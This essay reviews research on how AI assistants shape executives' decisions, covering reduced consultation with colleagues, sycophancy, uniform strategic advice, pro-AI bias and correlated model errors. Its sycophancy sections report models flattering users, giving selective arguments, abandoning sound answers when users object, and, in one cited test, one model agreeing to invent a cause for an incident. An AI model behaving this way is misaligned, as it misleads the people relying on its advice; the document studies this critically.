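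These results are evidence against the idea that AI greatly reduces the time people spend in meetings. They are weaker evidence that AI doesn't replace consultation with colleagues, because logs are a poor measure of consultation. The conversations easiest to replace are brief and informal, such as a question at someone's desk, and they don't appear in a calendar. A weekly meeting will usually last an hour even if the people in it have already settled the question with an assistant. The number of emails also doesn't show whether anyone asked for an opinion. In the acquisition example, the chief executive could decide without consulting the head of operations and still spend her usual hours in meetings.

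The Copilot experiments also used much weaker models than executives have now, because Microsoft ran them between September 2023 and October 2024. Workers in both groups could use other tools, such as ChatGPT, so the experiments compared easy access to AI with somewhat harder access. If ChatGPT had already replaced some conversations in both groups, the comparison would not have shown it.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company (791 in the version published in July 2026). The researchers randomly assigned them to work on real product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

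Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article about the same study, adds that AI broke down silos of professional expertise. With an assistant, a specialist can do some work that would otherwise need someone from another department. This especially helps people who have no such colleague to ask, but it also removes a practical reason for departments to consult each other. Warwick Business School suggests that companies may have to rethink how they organise teams.

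The experiment cannot show that people with AI choose to stop consulting colleagues, because the researchers decided who would work alone. But if one person with an assistant does as well as a team, a manager has a reason to staff the next project with one person. The proposal may be just as good, but the executive who reads it hears from fewer people who know the company. A score for the proposal's quality would not reflect that loss unless the missing person knew something that the remaining employee did not know and the assistant did not provide.

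### Whether AI removes only the routine questions

Even if all of this is true, leaders might still hear more from their colleagues. People have limited time for each other, and much of it goes on requests that a machine could handle. If the chief executive gets last quarter's sales figures from an assistant, she can spend her half hour with the head of sales asking whether next year's forecast is believable. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests a similar reason why meeting time had not fallen. AI can transcribe and summarise meetings, which may make live meetings more effective, and people may respond by moving more work into them, such as by holding more brainstorming sessions.

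In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, participants did not want to bother colleagues with searches for information, and some wrote that discussing such searches would change little. Colleagues who answer fewer trivial questions may also have more patience for difficult ones. An executive who already hears from all five of her advisers and uses an assistant only to prepare could ask them better questions, with no loss to anyone.

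However, the experiment's results do not fit the optimistic account very well. If AI mainly replaced routine questions, searches for information should have dropped the most. They dropped the least of the four, perhaps because people were already reluctant to ask colleagues for facts. Brainstorming, the kind of conversation that the spare time is supposed to allow, dropped the most. MyIQ's respondents also reported asking for fewer second opinions, which are hardly routine.

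People also use assistants for more than simple tasks. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reports that, of more than 100,000 Copilot conversations analysed, 49% supported what Microsoft calls cognitive work, such as analysing information, solving problems, evaluating and thinking creatively. Some of those conversations probably did not replace consultation with a colleague, because the worker would otherwise have thought the problem through alone.

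Asking a colleague a routine question can turn up useful information that the executive didn't ask for. Suppose a chief executive phones her head of operations to ask how quickly a competitor fills its orders. He tells her, then mentions that a friend who works there says the engineers are about to leave, which she would not have known to ask about. If she gets the delivery times from an AI assistant instead, she saves ten minutes but doesn't hear about the engineers. To make up for that, she would have to spend the ten minutes talking with him about something related enough to remind him of his friend.

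Executives might spend the time they save on other things. Neither the Copilot experiments nor the surveys of executives show that leaders use it to seek out people who disagree with them. Companies under pressure to cut costs may also treat the saved time as a reason to employ fewer people, which would leave executives with fewer views to hear.

In the experiment, using AI reduced help-seeking significantly less when participants wanted assurance than when they wanted to brainstorm. They still wanted a colleague's support for their own views, and one explained that someone who had been through the same project could offer context and validation that AI could not. This may be healthy for an ordinary employee, but it could be a problem for a chief executive, who already gets plenty of agreement from flatterers and friends. If she follows the same pattern, she will ask the assistant for new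 options and go to her colleagues mainly for reassurance about her choices.

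## Whether AI advice reinforces what a leader already thinks

Even a chief executive who still consults all her advisers may decide badly if her AI assistant tells her what she wants to hear. The assistant reinforces her view only if its answers lean towards what she already thinks and move her further in that direction. There is good evidence that AI answers lean towards the user's view, but much weaker evidence that they move people further towards it. In the broadest experiment so far, an ordinary assistant drew people slightly away from their initial leaning.

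### Why assistants tend to agree

A language model first learns to predict text, and this training doesn't specifically reward pleasing people. Developers then train it to give answers that people like, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring program that predicts what people will like, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

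Suppose two answers about an acquisition are equally accurate, but raters choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. A scoring program trained on thousands of such comparisons will come to favour agreement, and the model trained with it will become more agreeable. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, describe sycophancy as largely an unintended by-product of training on human ratings. In a 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were more cautious and thought human preferences were probably part of the cause. The raters are in much the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model of yes men, since they often can't check an answer and have to judge it against their own opinion.

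The most obvious form of sycophancy is flattery, such as calling a strategy bold and well reasoned. Selective argument is harder to spot because every statement in it may be true. A model might give a chief executive who favors buying a competitor four reasons to do it and one reason not to, but give the opposite mix to someone who leans against the deal. The chief executive would have to see both answers to notice the slant.

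A model can also give a sound answer and then drop it when the user objects. Changing an answer isn't always sycophancy. If the chief executive replies that the promised savings are already under contract, the model should reconsider because it has new information, but if she only says that she disagrees, it has no new reason to recommend the deal.

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things, which makes their results hard to compare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four behaviors that studies have measured: agreeing with false claims, approving of what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation. A model that corrects a wrong sales figure may still accept an executive's one-sided account of why the head of operations is being difficult.

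### How often models take the user's side

The best-known comparison between models and people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). On average, the 11 models tested affirmed something that a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

For 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' rate of affirming users was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether this is a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at about 58%, or a difference of 48 percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The labels on the paper's chart suggest percentage points.

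Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

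These were mostly personal matters, and the human answers came from strangers online, who had no reason to please the person asking. A chief executive's colleagues often do, as Park, Westphal and Stern found when they measured flattery, so the difference between an assistant and her usual human advisers is probably smaller than 49%.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested four models for sycophancy on business problems. They wrote three scenarios in which management gives a flawed instruction, then recorded whether each model accepted it, challenged it, or noted the problem and complied anyway.

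| Instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a product meant for a worldwide market | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Move half of the customers who buy bottles to tubes, without losing any bottle sales | Noted the problem, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
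| Invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The test has only one scenario of each kind, so it can't show which model is most reliable, and newer versions have since replaced all four models. Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers call the bottle instruction mathematically impossible, but a company could meet it by finding new customers for bottles, so a model that looks for a way to follow it is not clearly being sycophantic.

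Three of the four models did not invent a cause, but only one questioned the target of 100 users. This difference is the more useful result because a leader's mistakes are more likely to resemble the target. It sounds like an ordinary business goal, and someone would have to compare it with the rest of the plan to see that it makes no sense.

Another part of the study suggests that executives shouldn't judge advice by how confident it sounds. The researchers gave Gemini vague and clear versions of 30 management tasks, and a second model rated its answers from 1 to 5. Clearer tasks raised the score for following the task's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. The score for how actionable the advice was did not depend on clarity, so a vague question can produce a plan that looks as ready to carry out as one from a clear question.

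### Slanted words and changed decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether slanted answers change decisions. About 1,500 American adults took part in the experiment in March 2026, and each completed ten of 30 tasks. Some tasks resembled business decisions, such as forecasting a company's earnings, choosing how much to produce when demand is uncertain, or dividing $1,000 between savings and a share fund. Others involved sharing money with a stranger or judging a government policy.

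After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards a higher or a lower forecast. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. A typical chat lasted three minutes. It began with a ready-made message stating the participant's leaning, and participants could edit the message before sending it. Participants then made their final decision.

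The researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. AI had caused divergence if their decisions ended up further apart after a chat than without one, as would happen if it reinforced their leanings, and convergence if their decisions ended up closer together.

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. About 62% of its arguments were on the participant's side, and its average answer was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. A separate model did the counting, but research assistants who checked a sample agreed with it 79% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

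Despite this, the assistant brought opposing groups closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Without a chat, their decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the difference shrank by roughly a fifth. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimates suggested convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only ten. Divergence reached that level in one task, about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee.

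The estimate of 0.22 standard deviations of convergence may be somewhat too high. Three tasks had only two options, and in those a chat can make opposing groups look more alike just by adding randomness to their choices. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the estimate fell to 0.13, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

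One of the published conversations shows how an agreeable assistant can lead someone to reconsider. A participant could count the 1s in up to 20 tables of numbers for 25 cents each, and was leaning towards doing many. The assistant replied that more tables would mean more money, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. Later it worked out that 20 tables would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant settled on ten, although the assistant never said the original idea was wrong.

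### More sycophancy, more confidence

For the more sycophantic version, Conlon and Schwardmann added an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. Opposing groups were only 0.03 standard deviations closer than without a chat, which could easily be chance. So sycophancy pushes people towards their initial leaning, but even in this version it only offset the chat's tendency to bring opposing groups closer.

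The more sycophantic assistant made opposing groups diverge by about 0.12 standard deviations in how sure they were that their initial leaning was right, while the ordinary assistant did not. Even if a leader's decision stays the same, the extra confidence could make her less willing to hear objections.

In the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced participants' errors by about 0.12 standard deviations and made them more certain, so some of their extra confidence was justified. In the other tasks, participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but nobody could check whether they had. The more sycophantic assistant raised that confidence further.

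The results surprised most experts. The researchers asked 249 specialists, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict what a sycophantic assistant would do. 82% expected divergence, and only 10% expected at least as much convergence as the researchers found. The researchers had asked about sycophancy just before asking for the forecast, which may have made some of the specialists more pessimistic.

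To check whether the assistant they had picked was unusually honest, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. There was no clear trend since 2024.

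The comparison covered only each model's first reply, with no stored history. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made one model much more agreeable, so an assistant that has worked with an executive for months may be more slanted than these results suggest.

### How slanted advice can bring people closer together

Sycophantic advice can bring people's views closer together, because advice slanted towards someone's opinion may still be more moderate than that opinion. Suppose two directors value a competitor at $120 million and $80 million, and the evidence available to an assistant supports a value of $100 million. The assistant shifts its estimate $5 million towards each director's view, so the first hears $105 million and the second hears $95 million. If each director averages that estimate with their own, their valuations become $112.5 million and $87.5 million, and the gap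 between them shrinks from $40 million to $25 million.

| Slant towards each director ($ million) | What the assistant reports | Where the directors end up | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 120 and 80 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 and 100 | 110 and 90 | 20 |
| 5 | 105 and 95 | 112.5 and 87.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 | 40 |
| 25 | 125 and 75 | 122.5 and 77.5 | 45 |

With these numbers, the final difference is $20 million plus the slant. If the slant is $20 million, the assistant repeats each director's own number back to them, and both stay where they started. The assistant pushes them further apart only if it is more extreme than they are. An assistant that mostly agrees with people but mentions some facts on the other side usually won't be that extreme.

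The slant can still do harm when the directors' valuations converge. Suppose the seller wants $115 million. The director who values the company at $120 million would buy it without advice. Unslanted advice would lower her valuation to $110 million, and she would not buy. With a slant of $15 million, she hears $115 million, lowers her valuation only to $117.5 million, and still buys. The two directors' valuations are closer than before, at $35 million apart, but the slant has deprived her of the benefit of the advice.

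Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant, so their main result can't show how much better an even-handed assistant would have been. Their other findings suggest it would have helped more. People converged more when the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments and when it stated more facts. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than flattery did, so an executive who only turns off the compliments probably still has the larger problem of selective arguments.

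### What happens when people expect the slant

In the example, the directors accept the assistant's number without adjusting it. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people instead expect some sycophancy and adjust for it, much as a chief executive might discount praise from someone who wants a promotion. In their model, the assistant balances accuracy against pleasing the user, so its report equals its evidence plus a slant towards the user. The user subtracts the slant she expects, then combines what is left with her own view.

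The model gives a formula for how much the advice changes the difference between two people:

Change = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − starting difference]

Here w is the weight each person gives the advice, which was one half in the example. If the directors expect a slant of $5 million and get it, the gap between them changes by ½ × (0 − 40) = −20, so they end up $20 million apart. The result is the same with unslanted advice, or with a slant of $25 million if they expect all of it.

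Unexpected slant causes the trouble. If the directors expect a slant of $5 million and get $25 million, the change in their difference is ½ × (40 − 40) = 0. They stay $40 million apart, similar to what happened with the more sycophantic assistant. If they expect no slant and get $25 million, the difference grows to $45 million, as in the table.

An unpredictable slant also makes advice less useful to a user who estimates the slant correctly on average. The weight w she gives the advice equals the variance of her own estimate divided by the sum of the variances of her estimate, the assistant's evidence and the slant. If each director's estimate and the assistant's evidence have a typical error of $10 million, and the slant is perfectly predictable, the weight is 100 / (100 + 100) = ½. If the slant also varies by a typical $10 million, the weight falls to 100 / 300 = ⅓, and the advice leaves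 the directors about $27 million apart instead of $20 million when the slant is as expected.

Executives face this problem too, because the slant varies with the model and the wording of the question, as Parikh's tests showed.

There is some evidence that people do discount. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as the model predicts if experience teaches people what to expect. But frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as asking better questions. The main results would also look much the same if nobody discounted and the ordinary slant was mild, like the $5 million in the table. A better test would give people a very sycophantic assistant for several weeks and see whether they learned to correct for it.

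### Why other studies found harm

Several studies have found that sycophantic AI makes people more certain or more extreme. Most of these studies measured different outcomes, or compared AI with something else instead of with no AI.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a model that affirmed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, affirming advice had about the same effect whether participants believed it came from AI or from a person.

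The study by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence that affirming and critical answers have different effects, but it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The affirming model may have made people more self-righteous, the critical one may have made them more humble, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because people often took neutral answers as approval. An executive may likewise take an assistant's failure to object as support.

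Different comparisons probably also explain why the two studies' findings differ on what users want. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the affirming model's answers more highly and were 13% more willing to use that model again, so the researchers argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less than the ordinary one. People may prefer agreement to disapproval but see no benefit in more agreement than they already get. If so, competition between AI companies would maintain the current level of sycophancy but not raise it.

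Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions on four highly polarised issues in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not change people's attitudes, while models that were explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did. The increase described in the title therefore seems to depend on a stronger slant than ordinary assistants have.

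*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with convergence, because it concerns an ordinary version of GPT. It uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess that the numbers must rise by two, then test sequences that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule is that the numbers must increase, so they would learn more by trying 1, 2, 3.

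Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic AI chooses examples to fit the user's guess. A sensible person who mistakes those examples for a fair sample will grow more confident with each one but get no closer to the truth. In their experiment, people tried to guess a rule. Those who used the ordinary GPT became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, a small but statistically significant rise, without getting closer to the rule. People who saw random sequences that followed the rule did better, because some of the sequences contradicted their guesses.

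A chief executive can create the same problem by asking for examples of successful takeovers like the one she is planning. Five accurate examples will make the deal look safer, but they don't show how many similar takeovers failed. She would do better to ask how all comparable takeovers turned out.

This result and the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can both be true. An assistant can be worse than a fair sample of evidence, which is a demanding comparison, and still be better than nothing. The results may also differ because an assistant could help with a calculation or a forgotten consideration in the economic tasks, while the puzzle depended on seeing examples that did not fit.

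| Study | AI that people used | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary assistant | No AI | Decisions converged |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Assistant with instructions to build confidence | No AI | Decisions barely changed, but people became surer of their leaning |
| Cheng and colleagues | Model that affirmed the user | Model that disapproved | People felt more in the right |
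| Rathje and colleagues | Standard and explicitly sycophantic models | Not stated in Conlon and Schwardmann's summary | Only the explicit slant sometimes shifted political attitudes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary GPT | Random examples of the true rule | People became more confident without getting closer to the rule |

Ordinary assistants don't usually seem to push people toward more extreme decisions, at least in short conversations. There is stronger evidence that they can leave people overconfident, especially when their answers are strongly slanted or when people ask only for evidence that fits what they believe.

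### What may be different for executives

None of these experiments studied people who run companies. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were members of the public, and most of their bonuses were a few dollars. Some of the results are still encouraging for executives. Convergence was about as strong in financial and complex tasks as in others, and people who used AI for work converged at least as much as those who did not.

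The participants also had no colleagues to consult, so an assistant could only add to what they heard. But an executive may consult an assistant instead of a colleague. Suppose she values the competitor at $120 million, and talking to her finance chief would lower her estimate to $105 million. If she asks an assistant instead and ends up at $112.5 million, it has moved her away from her initial estimate, but less than the finance chief would have.

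Sycophancy could make leaders more likely to consult an AI assistant instead of a colleague. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that the effect in its title develops over time. If executives respond the same way, a leader used to an agreeable assistant may find the finance chief's objections more tiresome and ask for them less often.

Another difference is that the participants had no stake in an earlier plan. They had chosen their leaning a few minutes before, nobody else knew about it, and they could change their minds without consequence. A chief executive who has spent months on an acquisition and told the board that it will go ahead is likely to reveal a stronger leaning when she asks for advice. About 86% of the chats in the experiment began with the researchers' wording, in which the participant was "leaning toward" an option. That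 phrase is milder than "settled on", which raised agreement in Parikh's tests.

She may also stop asking whether the plan is right. If she asks for help defending the acquisition to the board, an assistant should give her supporting arguments. She can ask for objections instead, but she has less reason to once she has committed herself in public. Every participant in the experiment had a conversation about a decision that was still open, so the experiment can't show how an assistant affects a leader who no longer treats the decision as open.

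## Whether different AI systems give leaders the same advice

A chief executive who suspects that an assistant is flattering her can ask an assistant from another company the same question. That helps only if the second assistant might disagree. In the earlier valuation example, an unslanted assistant gave both directors the same estimate. If every other assistant gives that estimate too, asking them adds little, and an error in the estimate misleads both directors.

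Assistants from different companies may agree because developers train them on much of the same public writing and on similar human ratings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest that shared sources of training data and training on text written by other models may also contribute. They could not confirm either cause because developers keep the details of training secret. They also found that the scoring programs used in training matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. Training with a program that applies a single standard of quality does little to encourage answers that a minority would prefer.

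### The same strategy for different companies

In 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested whether models give companies in different situations the same strategic advice. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each simulation described a dilemma at a company and asked the model to choose between two solutions. Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*, a company newsletter, lists three preferences that almost all the models shared:

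| What the company has to decide | What the models favoured | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to compete | Differentiation, or offering something that competitors don't | Cost leadership, or producing more cheaply than competitors |
| How to use new technology | Augmentation, or helping employees do their work | Automation, or having machines do the work |
| Which results to put first | The long term | The short term |

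The seven models usually clustered around the same strategy, although the researchers expected the recommendations to vary if the models were weighing the details of each case. The preference often stayed strong when the researchers reworded the question or asked the models to analyze pros and cons. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina describes the choices as almost uniform regardless of context. "Trendslop" is the researchers' word for advice that follows management fashion. They think models pick up the tone people use when writing about business ideas, so that "augmentation" seems progressive and "commoditization" outdated.

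Suppose the manufacturing company in the acquisition example makes standard bolts, which customers buy almost entirely on price. Cost leadership may be its only realistic strategy. If the chief executive asks three assistants and they all recommend a premium range, she may mistake one popular idea for three separate opinions.

### Whether forced choices exaggerate the agreement

Making models choose between two options can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose seven models each rate differentiation slightly better than cost leadership, by 55 to 45. If they must name one option, all seven will name differentiation, and they will appear to agree completely. In a memo, the same models might give nearly half the space to cost leadership, and the chief executive would read a serious case for both. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options, which suggests that the format hid some of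 what the models would otherwise have written.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The models formed stable preferences based on small, incidental differences between the options, and the order of the options in the prompt could affect the choice. A strong preference in such a test may therefore have a trivial cause.

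The models may also agree because they are right. If most companies would do better to augment their employees' work than to automate it, good advisers will usually recommend augmentation. The finding shows that the recommendations varied little, but not how often they were wrong. A stricter test would include companies that experienced managers agree should pursue cost leadership, and check whether the models change their answer.

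Human advisers follow fashions too. The researchers compare the models to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Assistants that recommend a premium range narrow what the chief executive hears if they replace someone who would have disagreed, such as a sales manager who knows that customers won't pay more for a bolt, but not if her consultants would have recommended the same thing.

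This slant is easier to correct than sycophancy because it depends less on who is asking. An executive who knows that models favour differentiation can ask for the strongest case for cutting costs. The researchers still recommend models for generating alternatives and finding blind spots.

### Advice to choose AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models shared a preference for recommending AI. They gave the models 100 prompts about what to invest in, what to study, which career to pursue and what kind of company to start. Each model ranked its five best recommendations rather than choosing between two options. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and was usually first when it did. It was in nearly every list about what to study or what kind of company to start, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

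Trabelsi and colleagues do not treat this result as proof of bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. To test whether the models overrate AI, they compared the models' salary estimates for 2,004 jobs with official American records. They matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

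The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more than the jobs they were matched with. In a third experiment, the models overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications that AI programmes award by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programmes.

All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree estimates. An executive who checked one model's salary estimate against another's would probably have found support for the error. The models could not search the web in these tests, so an assistant that looks up current salaries may do better. But a search helps less with a question such as whether to spend $50 million on AI or on a new factory, because the answer can't be looked up. In Confluent's survey, the most common decision leaders used AI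 for was whether to adopt AI, so they may be asking for advice on a subject where the models share a bias.

### How similar open-ended answers are

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked, and report detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. To measure how similar two answers were, the researchers used software that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how close the lists are, with a maximum of 1. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

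*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong baseline, because any two sensible answers to one question will share a topic and a style, even if they disagree. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured is therefore real, but a large part of it comes from answering the same question.

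Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models and had a model label the idea in each one. About 80% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither study had human answers to the same request, so the figure doesn't show whether people's answers would have been more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's answers were.

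Rewording the request helped somewhat. One version told the model to consider which metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different approach. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear main idea, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. An executive who asks for an unfashionable strategy may therefore get one more often, without a wider choice of strategies.

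### How many opinions several advisers are worth

Similar answers do little harm if they are correct, but if advisers tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors), their agreement gives a leader only weak evidence that they are right. Kim and colleagues looked at questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the best assistants may not make their mistakes more varied.

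*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra advisers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for models' votes, and the same steps work for estimates such as a company's value. Suppose n advisers each give an estimate with the same error variance, σ². The correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

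The variance of the average estimate has two parts. The n advisers each contribute a variance of σ², and the n(n−1) ordered pairs of advisers each contribute a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives:

Variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n advisers are worth:

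m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

Suppose five advisers value a competitor, each with a typical error of $10 million. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about $4.5 million. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors (ρ) is 0.2, their average is as accurate as that of about 2.8 independent advisers, and the typical error is $6.0 million. If ρ is 0.8, it is only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent advisers, and the typical error is $9.2 million, slightly less than a single adviser's.

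| Correlation between errors (ρ) | What 5 advisers are worth | What 20 advisers are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/ρ. The third row uses a correlation among nine models from seven developers, reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. At that correlation, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

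Using assistants from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from competing companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Repeated answers from one model are probably even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from a single model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

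Kohli estimated that ten human judgements were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice what the nine models' votes were worth. However, that comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the human judgements came from the same pool. Kohli also treated those people as interchangeable, which could hide habits that some of them shared. Five executives who have worked together for years probably make more similar errors than strangers do.

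Measuring ρ, the correlation between advisers' errors, requires knowing the right answers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which would make them equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions. But models' answers also match when they are all right, so 1.6 could be too low. For a strategic decision such as an acquisition, the right answer may take years to emerge, and the company never learns what would have happened if it had decided differently.

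The formula also assumes that every pair of advisers is equally correlated, but in the acquisition example three of the five repeat the bank's argument and the other two reason independently. If all five gave estimates and the chief executive weighted them equally, their average would be worth only about 2.3 independent estimates (25/11), because the bank's view would get three-fifths of the weight. She could get the full value of three independent estimates by giving the bank's view a third of the weight, but only if she knew where the advisers' estimates came from.

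### When competitors use the same adviser

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can make decisions worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two companies each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each company can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both companies the same ranking. The companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

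When both companies use the algorithm, the one that chooses second is worse off. It gets the second name on a list that may contain a serious mistake, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it another chance to notice a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked too low. If the algorithm is only modestly more accurate than the evaluators, each company can do better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off on average if both used their own evaluators. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the companies should share it.

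Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculated the largest possible loss in a more general version of the model. If each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and each company chooses the source that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. They describe this result as reassuring because the loss could have been unlimited. Losing close to half the value of its decisions would still be serious for a company, but the bound covers only the worst case and doesn't estimate the usual loss.

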